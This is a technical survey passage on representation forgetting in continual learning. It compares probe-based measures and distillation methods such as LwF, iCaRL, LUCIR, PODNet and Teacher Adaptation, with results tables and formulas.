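In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with the same networks and trained a linear probe on each block of layers. The table shows the probes' accuracy (%) on the first task in the ResNet, next to the CKA scores from the earlier study.

| Block | Probe after task 1 | Probe after task 2 | Change | CKA |
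|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 63.5 | 64.6 | +1.1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 68.2 | 69.5 | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 71.3 | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 76.5 | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 80.1 | 79.0 | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| 6 (nearest the output) | 85.8 | 80.1 | −5.7 | 0.22 |

The network's own accuracy on the first task fell by more than 20 points, from about 85% to 63.6%, while the accuracy of the probe on the last block fell by less than 6. The fifth block had changed almost completely as measured by CKA, but its probe accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. In the VGG network, the last block had a much higher CKA of 0.66, and its probe accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Both studies found the loss near the output, but the loss measured by the probes is much smaller than the CKA scores suggest.

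In a larger experiment, Davari and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and then, in turn, on indoor scenes, 200 species of bird (the CUB dataset) and 102 kinds of flower. They compared plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to protect old tasks, with two methods meant to prevent forgetting. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, with a constant that sets the strength of the penalty.

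Under fine-tuning, the network's own accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply over the sequence. The probe's accuracy fell much less and came close to its accuracy under LwF. EWC with a strong penalty preserved ImageNet accuracy best by both measures, but it learned the new tasks less well than the other two methods. It reached 42.1% on scenes, 38.3% on birds and 79.1% on flowers when each was the current task, compared with 56.9%, 54.5% and 89.3% for fine-tuning and 57.6%, 43.1% and 85.3% for LwF.

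A shorter version of the experiment, with a VGG network and a single further task, gives exact figures for ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.6% before the new task. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy that remained afterwards and the accuracy on the new task, both in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet after birds: network / probe | Birds | ImageNet after scenes: network / probe | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
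| Fine-tuning | 50.9 / 64.5 | 74.5 | 53.6 / 66.4 | 74.7 |
| LwF | 63.6 / 67.2 | 75.7 | 65.3 / 68.0 | 74.8 |
| EWC, weak penalty | 50.8 / 64.0 | 74.5 | 54.6 / 65.9 | 74.7 |
| EWC, strong penalty | 60.3 / 67.5 | 72.7 | 64.1 / 68.5 | 72.7 |

After the bird task, LwF's accuracy was 12.7 points higher than fine-tuning's when measured with the network's own head, but only 2.7 points higher when measured with the probe. Most of distillation's gain here came from keeping the head matched to the features.

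On Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes and 50 passes over each, fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on the first task from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe at the end of the sequence still reached 64.8%. With LwF, the network ended at 36.2% and the probe at 70.1%. With replay of five stored images per class, the network ended at 52.1% and the probe at 74.2%. The three methods thus differed by up to 31 points in network accuracy and up to 9 in probe accuracy. There was no EWC run on this benchmark.

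Features that survive in this way can still be used to classify images. Davari and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, without storing old images for training. After training, they computed a prototype for each class from five of its images and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest prototype. Average accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 54.8% for replay with the same number of images and 47.7% for LwF.

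### Setting the loss against what the task added

A probe can do well on a task that the network has never seen, because features learned for one set of photographs often help with another. A high score after forgetting is therefore weak evidence that the network remembers anything about the task itself. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, raised this objection and proposed to measure the loss relative to what the network had gained from the task. Take either the network's own accuracy on a task or the probe's, and write $a_{\text{before}}$ for its value just before training on the task, $a_{\text{after}}$ for its value just after, and $a_{\text{later}}$ for its value once the network has learned some further tasks. Relative forgetting is

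$$\mathrm{rF}=\frac{a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{later}}}{a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{before}}}.$$

The numerator is the usual measure of forgetting, and the denominator is the improvement from training on the task. A value of 0 means the whole improvement remains, and 1 means all of it is lost.

Suppose a task has five classes, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Before training on the task, the network is at 20%, but a probe already reaches 65% using features from earlier tasks. Training brings both to 90%. Several tasks later, the network is at 25% and the probe at 67%. In absolute terms, the network has lost 65 points and the probe only 23. But the network had gained 70 points from the task and the probe 25, so relative forgetting, the fraction of that gain lost, is 0.93 for the outputs and 0.92 for the features.

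Hess and colleagues found this pattern on Split MiniImageNet, which has 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained on the first 19 tasks, with 50 passes over each, and held out the last. Under plain fine-tuning, the features and the outputs both lost nearly all the improvement from a task, except for the first few tasks. For those, relative forgetting levelled off in the features after one or two new tasks but kept rising in the outputs.

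To find out what was left of those first tasks, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task missing, and compared probes on that task:

$$\mathrm{EXC}_{i,j}=A^{*}_{i,j}-A^{*,\,-j}_{i,j},$$

where $A^{*}_{i,j}$ is again the probe's accuracy on task $j$ after training up to task $i$, and the superscript $-j$ marks the network that skipped task $j$. The second network cannot remember the task, so any lasting advantage of the first must come from information specific to it. For the first nine tasks, the advantage was between 11.9 and 23.4 points just after training on the task in question. At the end of the sequence it was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, and the margins of error were too wide to tell whether anything specific remained. What had looked like memory of the early tasks was information that the later tasks could also supply. The comparison cannot distinguish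 between shared features that the network kept throughout and features that it lost and learned again.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the figures from Davari and colleagues concern the first task in a sequence, where Hess and colleagues also found little feature forgetting. The ImageNet result is harder to attribute to shared information, since a network could hardly learn to separate 1,000 classes from some 6,000 photographs of birds. Many of the old features probably do remain intact when large-scale training is followed by brief training on a small dataset.

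Relative forgetting also has a weakness, because it divides by the accuracy a task added, so losing a gain of two points counts as heavily as losing a gain of 50. The probe's absolute accuracy is more useful to someone who only wants to recognise the old classes and has the examples to refit the head.

### What the lost features would have been worth

If forgotten features were useful only for their own task, a network would not need them once that task no longer mattered. Hess and colleagues tested this by saving a copy of the feature extractor after every task, concatenating the feature vectors from all the copies, and training a probe on them for a held-out task. This ensemble learns exactly as the fine-tuned network does but keeps all the features it has learned.

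Between the end of the first task and the end of the sequence, accuracy on the unseen task improved by 27.4% for the ensemble and 9.3% for the fine-tuned network. The ensemble's longer feature vector explains little of this difference, because the ensemble kept a clear lead when the experimenters compressed the vector to the original length. Forgetting therefore slows the growth of generally useful features. However, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* that even such an ensemble does worse than training on all the data together.

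The same test can be used to compare methods. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) penalises changes to important weights, much as EWC does, and PackNet reserves a separate part of the network's weights for each task. The left column shows the probe's average accuracy (%) across tasks, measured on each task just after training on it. The right column shows the improvement on the unseen task over an untrained network, in percentage points.

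| Method | Accuracy on each new task | Gain on the unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| MAS | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| LwF | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

Replay and MAS reduced relative forgetting, but they also learned less from each task, so their features were no better for the unseen task than those of plain fine-tuning. PackNet forgot nothing, but what it learned for one task hardly helped with another. LwF came closest to the ensemble. On the sixth task, which Hess and colleagues examined with the exclusion baseline, it kept some task-specific information, while replay and MAS did not. These results favor distillation more than the ImageNet experiments did, because those measured only the first task, where the features contained little that could be forgotten.

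Storing 100 images per class instead of 20 also raised replay's gain on the unseen task, from 24.7 to 30.9 points. Adding the network's stored old outputs to the 20-image replay raised the gain only to 27.1 points and mainly protected the head.

### Online training and a single head

Almost all these experiments train offline and name the task at test time, so the network never has to choose between an old class and a new one, which is where a class-incremental learner makes many of its errors. Each probe also separates only the classes within one task, so it can score well even if the features of old cats have become indistinguishable from those of new lynxes. Hess and colleagues restricted their probes this way so that the growing number of classes would not count as forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues included an experiment with a single head and no task label, in which the categories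 stayed the same but their members changed, for example from foxes to raccoons among medium-sized mammals. There too, the layers nearest the output changed most.

Davari and colleagues repeated their Split CIFAR-100 experiment online, still telling the network which task each image belonged to, and the results look quite different. After a single pass over the first task's data, the network reached only 18.6% accuracy on that task's ten classes. After fine-tuning on all ten tasks, its accuracy on those classes was 12.2% with its own classifier, but a probe reached 39.8%. The later tasks had probably made the features more useful for the first one, because one pass had left the network far from fully trained.

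LwF did badly under these conditions. On the first task, the network finished at 13.4% and the probe at 29.5%. LwF's teacher is the network as it stood at the end of a task, and after one pass that network had learned little worth preserving. Averaged over all tasks, the probe reached 36.0% under LwF and 36.4% under fine-tuning, compared with 43.5% for replay with 20 images per class. Single figures from this experiment may be unreliable, since replay with five images per class scored below fine-tuning on the first task but above it on average.

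The online runs also show that output accuracy can be a misleading measure of feature quality. Under fine-tuning, making the network four times as wide raised average probe accuracy from 36.4% to 41.7% but lowered the network's own average accuracy from 22.3% to 19.8%.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the class-incremental setting directly, though offline, and varied the size of the replay buffer. A probe could still separate old classes when the buffer was small. Raising the network's own accuracy to the same level required far larger buffers, and the gap between the two closed completely only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The gap was wide with a single head for all classes and much narrower with one head per task, so experiments with separate heads probably understate how much forgetting occurs in the head.

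In their explanation, long training on a few stored images makes the network map all the stored images of a class to almost the same feature vector, while other images of the class remain spread out. Many different boundaries then separate the stored images perfectly, and the training loss does not push the head toward one that also fits the rest of the class. The network also places the stored images' average feature vector further out than the true class average, which is a second source of error in the boundary's position.

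Lanzillotta and colleagues also derive a guarantee that old classes stay partly separable with any buffer that is not empty. They measure separability as

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)},$$

the squared distance between two class means divided by the total spread of the classes around them. In their model this ratio does not fall to zero as training continues, as long as there is some replay. The guarantee applies after very long training and ignores the early phase, which is most of what an online learner goes through.

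Evidence on pretrained networks is mixed. Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no feature forgetting in them, even with minimal replay. Hess and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on tasks made from a subset of ImageNet, and its features quickly lost their initial generality. Replay may account for part of the difference, but the training schedules differed too.

### Which features disappear

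A probe's accuracy is a single number for a whole task, so it cannot show which features the network has lost. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each feature vector using only a few of many separate patterns. They also fitted a linear map from a network's current features back to its old ones. This is a stricter test than training a new probe, because the map must reconstruct the old features well enough for a classifier trained on them to work again.

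The map restored most of the lost accuracy for every method, but all of it only for LwF. Over ten tasks, patterns became harder to recover under fine-tuning and under DER++, the replay method that stores old outputs, but stayed almost equally recoverable under LwF. Filus and colleagues found no pattern that had vanished entirely, but they used an extreme criterion that counted a pattern as vanished only if a classifier completely failed to detect it. These tests also supplied the task identity.

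Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a theory of how such losses arise. They use the word feature for a single pattern, such as the colour yellow, which a layer records as a direction $\phi_i$ in its feature space. A layer can record more patterns than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap makes each pattern harder to read, and the capacity

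$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

measures how much of its direction a pattern has to itself. It is 1 when the pattern overlaps with no other.

Later training can rotate a pattern's direction or change its length. If the pattern's capacity stays at 1, refitting the layers that use it repairs the damage, as with a misaligned head. A loss of capacity is worse because later layers cannot restore it. Suppose two patterns have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Each has a capacity of $1/(1+0.36)$, about 0.74. If one direction shrinks to a length of 0.2, its pattern's capacity drops to 0.10. Without the overlap, the capacity would have stayed at 1.

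In their toy model, Masip and colleagues found that a pattern that never occurs in the new task receives no gradient and stays intact, unless weight decay (a constant pull of all weights towards zero) makes it fade. Patterns change most when both tasks use them but they point to opposite answers. Similarly, Ramasesh and colleagues mixed images from the old task into the new one in varying proportions and saw the most forgetting when the two tasks were moderately similar.

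Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, tested whether superposition itself causes forgetting. They built an artificial world with 50 known patterns, so that they could measure each one separately. A fixed random network turned combinations of patterns into signals of 2,000 numbers, and a second network learned to classify these signals after squeezing them through a layer with as few as five dimensions. It learned one task after another with replay. If $w_i$ is that layer's response to pattern $i$ alone, the strength and overlap of the pattern are

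$$R_i=\lVert w_i\rVert,\qquad S_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{w_j\cdot w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert}\right)^2.$$

They then fitted an equation that predicts how fast a pattern's strength changes from its current strength, its overlap with other patterns and the time since it first appeared. Weak patterns that overlapped heavily with others lost the most strength. Strong patterns held up even when they overlapped heavily, so overlap alone does not predict forgetting. New patterns were more fragile than established ones. Patterns that occurred in few inputs overlapped more, but they also tended to be stronger.

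The study measures the length of a response rather than accuracy. No two of its tasks share a pattern, so it excludes the conflicts that Masip and colleagues identify as the worst case. The terms in the fitted equation also varied between runs, although the main relationships kept their direction. If real networks behave this way, a single pass over the data puts old features at risk, because each pattern has little time to strengthen before the next task arrives.

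## Distillation from a frozen copy of the network: matching outputs or matching features

A simple way to use distillation in continual learning is to save a copy of the network at the end of a task and keep it fixed as the teacher for the next one. Depending on the method, the student has to reproduce the teacher's class scores, its feature vectors, or only some summary of them. This choice determines which changes to the features the loss penalizes and how freely the network can change to learn new classes.

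### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to add tasks to a network whose old training data were no longer available. They run every image of the new task through the saved network and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes. They then add a head for the new classes and train it alone until it converges. Finally, they train the whole network, including the old head, on the loss

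$$L=L_{\text{new}}-\lambda\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old}}p_k\log q_k,$$

where $p$ holds the recorded probabilities and $q$ the current ones, both softened with a temperature of 2. The second term differs from the Kullback-Leibler divergence only by a constant, so its gradient is the same. Given a photograph of a sparrow, the network has to learn the label "sparrow" while still giving the old classes the probabilities they had before. Other reasonable measures of the mismatch worked about as well.

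In one experiment, a network trained on ImageNet learned to recognise 200 species of bird. Fine-tuning reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 57.0% to 50.9%, while Learning without Forgetting (LwF) reduced it to 54.7%. LwF also did slightly better on the birds, at 57.7% compared with 57.0% for fine-tuning. Freezing the old network and training only new layers on top left ImageNet accuracy unchanged but reached only 52.5% on the birds.

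Training the new head alone first mattered far more for fine-tuning than for LwF. Without that step, ImageNet accuracy fell to 42.5% under fine-tuning but only to 53.5% under LwF. LwF's distillation penalty therefore prevented most of the damage that an untrained head causes.

### Adding stored images

Li and Hoiem's network knew which task each test image belonged to. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, used distillation in the class-incremental setting, together with a store of up to 2,000 old images. Their network turns each logit into a separate score between 0 and 1, $g_k=1/(1+e^{-z_k})$. Before each new task, it records its scores $\hat g_k$ for the old classes on all new and stored images. The loss for one image is then

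$$-\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{new}}\big[y_k\log g_k+(1-y_k)\log(1-g_k)\big]-\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old}}\big[\hat g_k\log g_k+(1-\hat g_k)\log(1-g_k)\big],$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. For a stored image, the recorded scores replace the label, so the network learns that the image shows a dog only to the extent that its previous version recognised the dog.

Because the head can become misaligned with the features, iCaRL instead assigns each test image to the class with the nearest prototype. It computes the prototypes from the current features of the stored images, so they change as the feature extractor does.

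Rebuffi and colleagues switched distillation and the prototypes on and off separately. The table shows percentage accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, measured at the end of each task and then averaged, with 70 passes over each task. The methods in the first four columns of results all use stored images in training.

| Classes per task | Head, no distillation | Head, distillation | Prototypes, no distillation | Prototypes, distillation (iCaRL) | Head, distillation, no stored images |
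|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 36.6 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 56.7 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 61.2 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 58.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 64.1 | 44.4 |
| 50 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 64.5 |

Distillation raised the head's accuracy by 6.7 points with two tasks of 50 classes, but lowered it by 20.4 points with 50 tasks of two classes. This is probably because each teacher learned its old classes from the previous teacher, so errors accumulated over 49 rounds of distillation. The features degraded much less, since prototypes computed from them still reached 57.0% accuracy. Distillation without stored images was nearly useless on the long sequence, and its errors were biased towards recently learned classes.

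### Counting the directions each penalty constrains

Suppose the feature vector has 512 numbers and there are 10 old classes, so the head $W$ is a matrix with 10 rows and 512 columns. Training changes the feature vector of some image by $\Delta$. If the head stays fixed, the logits change by $W\Delta$, and the two kinds of penalty, written as squared distances, are

$$\text{logit matching: }\lVert W\Delta\rVert^2,\qquad\text{feature matching: }\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

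The logit penalty is zero whenever $\Delta$ is orthogonal to all ten class vectors, so logit matching constrains at most 10 directions in the 512-dimensional feature space and leaves at least 502 free. Matching probabilities constrains at most nine, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Feature matching constrains all 512. These counts apply to a single image, but all images share the same weights, so keeping even ten logits fixed on each of thousands of images restricts the network considerably.

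Logit matching lets the student change its features along directions that the old head ignores, so it can learn new distinctions. If the teacher gives sparrows and finches the same feature vector, feature matching penalizes any separation between them, but logit matching lets the student separate them along these directions without penalty.

The same freedom can reduce accuracy on old classes when the network chooses among all classes. Suppose two old classes have the class vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an image of the first has the feature vector (2, 1, 0). If training moves this feature vector to (2, 1, 5), the old logits are still 2 and 1, so the logit penalty is zero, while the feature penalty is 25. But if a new class has the vector (0, 0, 1), its score for the image has risen from 0 to 5, and the network now misclassifies the image. If the image's task were given, the network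 would not compare the new class's score with the old ones. Feature matching prevents this error, although the new class vector could still turn towards the old feature vector.

The count changes when the head moves too. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(WA^{-1})(Af)=Wf,$$

so the features can move in all 512 directions without any change in the logits, provided the head makes the opposite adjustment. The earlier example of two classes swapping places is such a case if the head also swaps its rows. The old outputs survive, but prototypes computed before the move no longer match the features. Feature matching has a different gap, because a moving head can change the outputs even when the features stand still. Methods that match features therefore often freeze the class vectors of the old classes.

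### A controlled comparison

Li and Hoiem compared LwF with Less Forgetting Learning, a method from the same period that penalises changes to the feature vector and freezes the old head. Both methods used the same networks, tasks and number of training passes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the new task VOC (photographs of everyday objects), which is measured by mean average precision.

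| Old task → new task | Old task: outputs / features matched | New task: outputs / features matched |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → VOC | 56.2 / 56.2 | 76.1 / 75.7 |
| ImageNet → birds | 54.7 / 52.8 | 57.7 / 55.1 |
| ImageNet → indoor scenes | 55.9 / 55.5 | 64.5 / 63.6 |
| ImageNet → handwritten digits | 49.8 / 46.9 | 99.3 / 98.7 |
| Places365 → VOC | 50.6 / 50.8 | 70.2 / 69.5 |
| Places365 → birds | 47.9 / 48.6 | 34.8 / 33.1 |
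| Places365 → indoor scenes | 50.9 / 50.7 | 75.2 / 74.7 |

Feature matching did worse than LwF on the new task in all seven cases, as expected from its tighter constraint, and it did not reliably protect the old task better. The tighter constraint does not fully explain the worse new-task results. When Li and Hoiem varied the weight of the LwF penalty and compared the methods at equal old-task accuracy, LwF did better than feature matching on the new task for one pair of tasks and about equally well for another.

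The comparison is not fully controlled, because one method freezes the old head and the other trains it. The models also receive the task label at test time, so classes from a new task cannot outscore those from an old one. Feature matching may therefore help more in the class-incremental setting than it does here.

*Contrastive Supervised Distillation for Continual Representation Learning* (Barletti, Biondi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two targets on CIFAR-100, split into two tasks of 50 classes. It measured how often a test image's nearest neighbour in feature space belonged to the same class, which does not involve the head. LwF scored 64.0% on old classes and 59.4% on new ones. A feature loss that matches only the overall distribution of features scored 61.8% and 60.9%, so it retained less of the old classes and learned the new ones better. Fine-tuning scored 37.4% and 64.1%. Matching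 features is therefore not always stricter than matching outputs, since a loss on the distribution of features still lets each image's features change.

Barletti and colleagues' own method adds a second loss to logit distillation. This loss pulls the student's features towards the teacher's features for any image of the same class, and away from the teacher's features for images of other classes. A feature can therefore move within its class without increasing the loss much. The combination scored highest among the distillation methods on both halves, at 65.1% and 61.6%.

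### Holding the direction of the final feature

Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, moved the penalty from the outputs to the features in a class-incremental method usually called LUCIR. They had noticed that the class vectors of new classes grow much longer than those of old ones, which biases the head towards new classes. They therefore used cosine scores, which ignore length. Their starting point was a penalty on changes in the old classes' scores,

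$$L_{\text{score}}=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old}}\big|\cos(w_k,f)-\cos(w_k^{\text{old}},f^{\text{old}})\big|,$$

where the superscript marks the teacher's vectors. This loss preserves the angles between features and class vectors, but all of them can rotate together. Hou and colleagues closed this gap by freezing the old class vectors and penalising the angle between the old and new features of each image:

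$$L_{\text{feature}}=1-\cos(f^{\text{old}},f).$$

The loss constrains 511 of the feature vector's 512 directions, leaving only its length free to change. Changes in length do not harm the old classes because the head does not use length.

Replacing output matching with feature matching raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the network learned 50 classes first and the other 50 over five tasks. This result supports feature matching with a fixed head in the class-incremental setting, whereas Li and Hoiem's experiments supported output matching when the task was known.

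The complete LUCIR method also includes a loss that separates stored old images from new classes. When the second 50 classes arrived as a single task, LUCIR reached 62.3% with its head and 60.2% with prototypes, while iCaRL reached 51.8% with its head and 59.1% with prototypes. Prototypes had an advantage over the head in iCaRL but not in LUCIR, which suggests that LUCIR's head remained well aligned with the features.

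### Pooling the activations inside the network

A penalty on the final feature vector does not directly constrain the layers below it. Douillard, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *PODNet*, added penalties on intermediate layers and tested how strict they should be. A convolutional layer produces activations $a_{c,i,j}$, one for each channel $c$ (a detector for some visual pattern) at each row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid over the image. The strictest loss compares every activation with the teacher's:

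$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\sum_{c,i,j}\big(a^{\text{old}}_{c,i,j}-a_{c,i,j}\big)^2.$$

PODNet instead adds up the activations along each row and each column, and compares only the sums:

$$L_{\text{spatial}}=\sum_{c,i}\Big(\sum_j a^{\text{old}}_{c,i,j}-\sum_j a_{c,i,j}\Big)^2+\sum_{c,j}\Big(\sum_i a^{\text{old}}_{c,i,j}-\sum_i a_{c,i,j}\Big)^2.$$

Activity can therefore move within a row only if an opposite move in another row keeps the column sums the same. In practice, Douillard and colleagues square the activations before summing them and scale the resulting vectors to unit length. They also penalise the squared distance between the final feature vectors.

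The table compares several versions of the distillation loss on CIFAR-100. The network first learned 50 classes, then 50 more one at a time, with 20 stored images per old class and 160 passes over each task's data. The second column gives the maximum number of values each loss constrains in a layer with 64 channels and an 8 by 8 grid. The last two columns give average accuracy in per cent, with classification by prototypes.

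| What the loss compares in intermediate layers | Numbers constrained | Without a penalty on the final feature | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.6 | 53.3 |
| Every activation | 4,096 | 42.2 | 49.7 |
| Sums over channels | 64 | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| Sums over the whole grid | 64 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| Sums over rows and over columns | 960 | 61.4 | 61.4 |

Matching every activation hardly helped, even though Douillard and colleagues tuned the strength of each loss on validation data. Matching sums of activations raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points when there was no penalty on the final feature. The loosest losses were not the best, and the two that constrain 64 numbers gave different results, so accuracy depends on which changes a loss allows as well as how many.

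Douillard and colleagues also measured accuracy on old and new classes separately. Adding the row and column penalty to the penalty on the final feature raised accuracy by 7 points on the oldest classes and lowered it by 0.2 on the newest. Matching every activation raised accuracy by only 5 points on the oldest classes and lowered it by 2 on the newest.

PODNet strengthens its penalties as old classes accumulate, by a factor of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of classes seen and $n$ the number in the current task. When the hundredth class arrives alone, the penalty is ten times its base strength. A penalty this strong helps only if the teacher's features are good. With an initial task of 50 classes, PODNet reached 61.4% and LUCIR 48.6%, both with prototypes. With an initial task of ten classes followed by 90 single-class tasks, PODNet reached 45.1% and LUCIR 42.3%. The longer sequence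 accounts for part of PODNet's fall, but its lead over LUCIR also shrank from 12.8 points to 2.8. An online learner's first teacher is even weaker because it has made only one pass over the data, which is one reason snapshots work poorly on a stream.

### Keeping only relations or subspaces

A penalty can also leave individual features free to move and preserve only how they relate to each other. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *New Insights for the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning*, used such a loss in MuFAN, a replay method for single-pass training. It takes $N$ stored samples from each old task and compares those of consecutive tasks. Let $v_i$ be the network's vector for sample $i$ of one task, and $u_1,\dots,u_N$ its vectors for the samples of the next. The method turns their cosines into proportions that add up to 1, and trains the network to keep the teacher's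 proportions:

$$\psi_{i,n}=\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,u_n))}{\sum_m\exp(\cos(v_i,u_m))},\qquad L=-\sum_{i,n}\psi^{\text{old}}_{i,n}\log\psi_{i,n},$$

summed over all pairs of consecutive old tasks. The whole feature space can rotate without penalty, and every vector can change its length. With five samples per task, the loss constrains at most 20 numbers for each pair of tasks, because each sample has five proportions of which only four can vary independently. Matching the ten vectors themselves would constrain 5,120 numbers if each had 512.

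Jung and colleagues added this loss to replay with ordinary logit distillation. On CORe50, an object-recognition benchmark with ten tasks, forgetting fell from 7.1 to 4.6 points, and accuracy on each task just after learning it stayed at about 52.6%. On Split miniImageNet, forgetting fell from 4.0 to 3.5 points. The effect was larger when the network received richer inputs from a pretrained encoder. With these inputs, forgetting on CORe50 fell from 11.5 to 5.0 points, while accuracy on newly learned tasks fell from 65.3% to 64.2%. The network was given the task's identity in these tests, but the results show that a loose constraint can reduce forgetting with little loss of accuracy on new tasks, even in single-pass training.

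Roy, D'urso and colleagues (2026), in *SPREAD*, preserve the directions in which the features vary most. Their networks control robot arms and learn a sequence of manipulation tasks from demonstrations. The columns of a matrix $F$ hold the feature vectors for a batch of inputs. A singular value decomposition finds the $r$ strongest directions in these vectors, which form the columns of $U$, and the matrix $P=UU^{\top}$ removes everything outside them. With $t$ for the teacher and $s$ for the student, the loss is

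$$L=\lVert P_tF_t-P_sF_s\rVert_F^2+\lVert P_tF_s-P_sF_t\rVert_F^2.$$

SPREAD uses 48 of 64 directions. The other 16 can change with little increase in the distillation loss, as long as they stay too weak to enter the student's own top 48.

If $r$ is 64, the projections remove nothing and the loss is twice the squared distance between features, so varying $r$ compares full feature matching with looser versions. On a set of ten tasks with different goals, success on earlier tasks fell by 16 points with all 64 directions, by 9 with 48 and by 6 with 32. Average success on new tasks was 76%, 78% and 74%, respectively. Constraining fewer directions seems to have reduced forgetting, but the results come from three runs, and the margins of error on forgetting were 8, 5 and 4 points.

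Roy and colleagues also compared drift between consecutive tasks under SPREAD and M2Distill, an earlier method that matches raw features by distance. On tasks with different objects, features from the overhead camera drifted by an average of 0.095 with SPREAD and 0.356 with M2Distill. For the camera on the robot's wrist, drift stayed below 0.5 with SPREAD but peaked above 2.7 with M2Distill. SPREAD also reduced drift in the language features by more than 75%.

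These drift figures come from a single run, and SPREAD also changes how the network distils its actions, so the subspace loss may not explain the whole difference. Less drift did not reduce forgetting here either. On the same set of tasks, success on earlier ones fell by 8 points under both methods, although SPREAD had a higher success rate on new tasks (81% compared with 75%).

### Images that the teacher does not know

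LwF computes its penalty only on images of the new task, which Li and Hoiem warned may represent the old task's domain poorly. A network can reproduce its old outputs on photographs of birds and still change its outputs on photographs of kitchens. When a network trained on Places365, a large collection of scenes, then learned the bird species, its accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 points under fine-tuning, 3.8 under LwF, and 1.5 when training included the old images. When the new task was handwritten digits, ImageNet accuracy fell by 7.3 points under LwF and 0.1 when training included the old images.

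Batch normalisation is another problem because it can make the teacher's and student's outputs differ even when their weights are identical. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each activation and divide the result by a standard deviation. During training, the student computes these statistics from the current batch, while the frozen teacher uses averages stored from its old task. Suppose an activation is 6. If the teacher's stored mean and standard deviation are both 2, its layer outputs 2. If the new images have a mean of 6, the student's layer outputs 0. The distillation loss then changes the student's weights to compensate for a difference that forgetting did not cause.

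Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt Your Teacher*, proposed Teacher Adaptation, which keeps the teacher's weights frozen but updates its normalisation statistics on the new images. They tested it with no stored images and 200 passes over each task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, first with the usual frozen teacher and then with the adapted one, for two forms of logit distillation. One compares probabilities across all old classes, and the other a separate score for each class, as iCaRL does.

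| Benchmark | Probabilities: frozen / adapted | Separate scores: frozen / adapted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 equal tasks | 42.5 / 45.3 | 39.4 / 44.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 equal tasks | 31.9 / 37.1 | 32.9 / 36.8 |
| CIFAR-100, half the classes first, 26 tasks | 17.6 / 26.2 | 19.1 / 26.1 |
| ImageNet subset, half the classes first, 11 tasks | 57.9 / 57.2 | 56.2 / 52.1 |
| Six specialised datasets in turn, 6 tasks | 56.0 / 57.2 | 60.1 / 55.8 |
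| Six specialised datasets in turn, 24 tasks | 30.1 / 42.9 | 32.6 / 45.5 |

The remedy helped most on long sequences, where the statistics change often. It helped less, and sometimes did harm, when a large first task had already provided statistics that suited the later data.

Szatkowski and colleagues found further support for this explanation by training the teacher's weights on the new data at a low learning rate. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, this raised final accuracy from 27.5% to about 31%, close to the 32.2% reached by Teacher Adaptation. When they trained the weights but kept the old statistics, accuracy stayed between 27% and 28%, so nearly all the gain came from updating the statistics.

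Networks that replaced batch normalisation with methods that don't depend on the batch did worse than the ordinary frozen teacher. Szatkowski and colleagues note that learners with enough stored images may not need the remedy, since old images in each batch keep the student's statistics closer to the teacher's.

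## Dark Experience Replay: storing old outputs in the buffer

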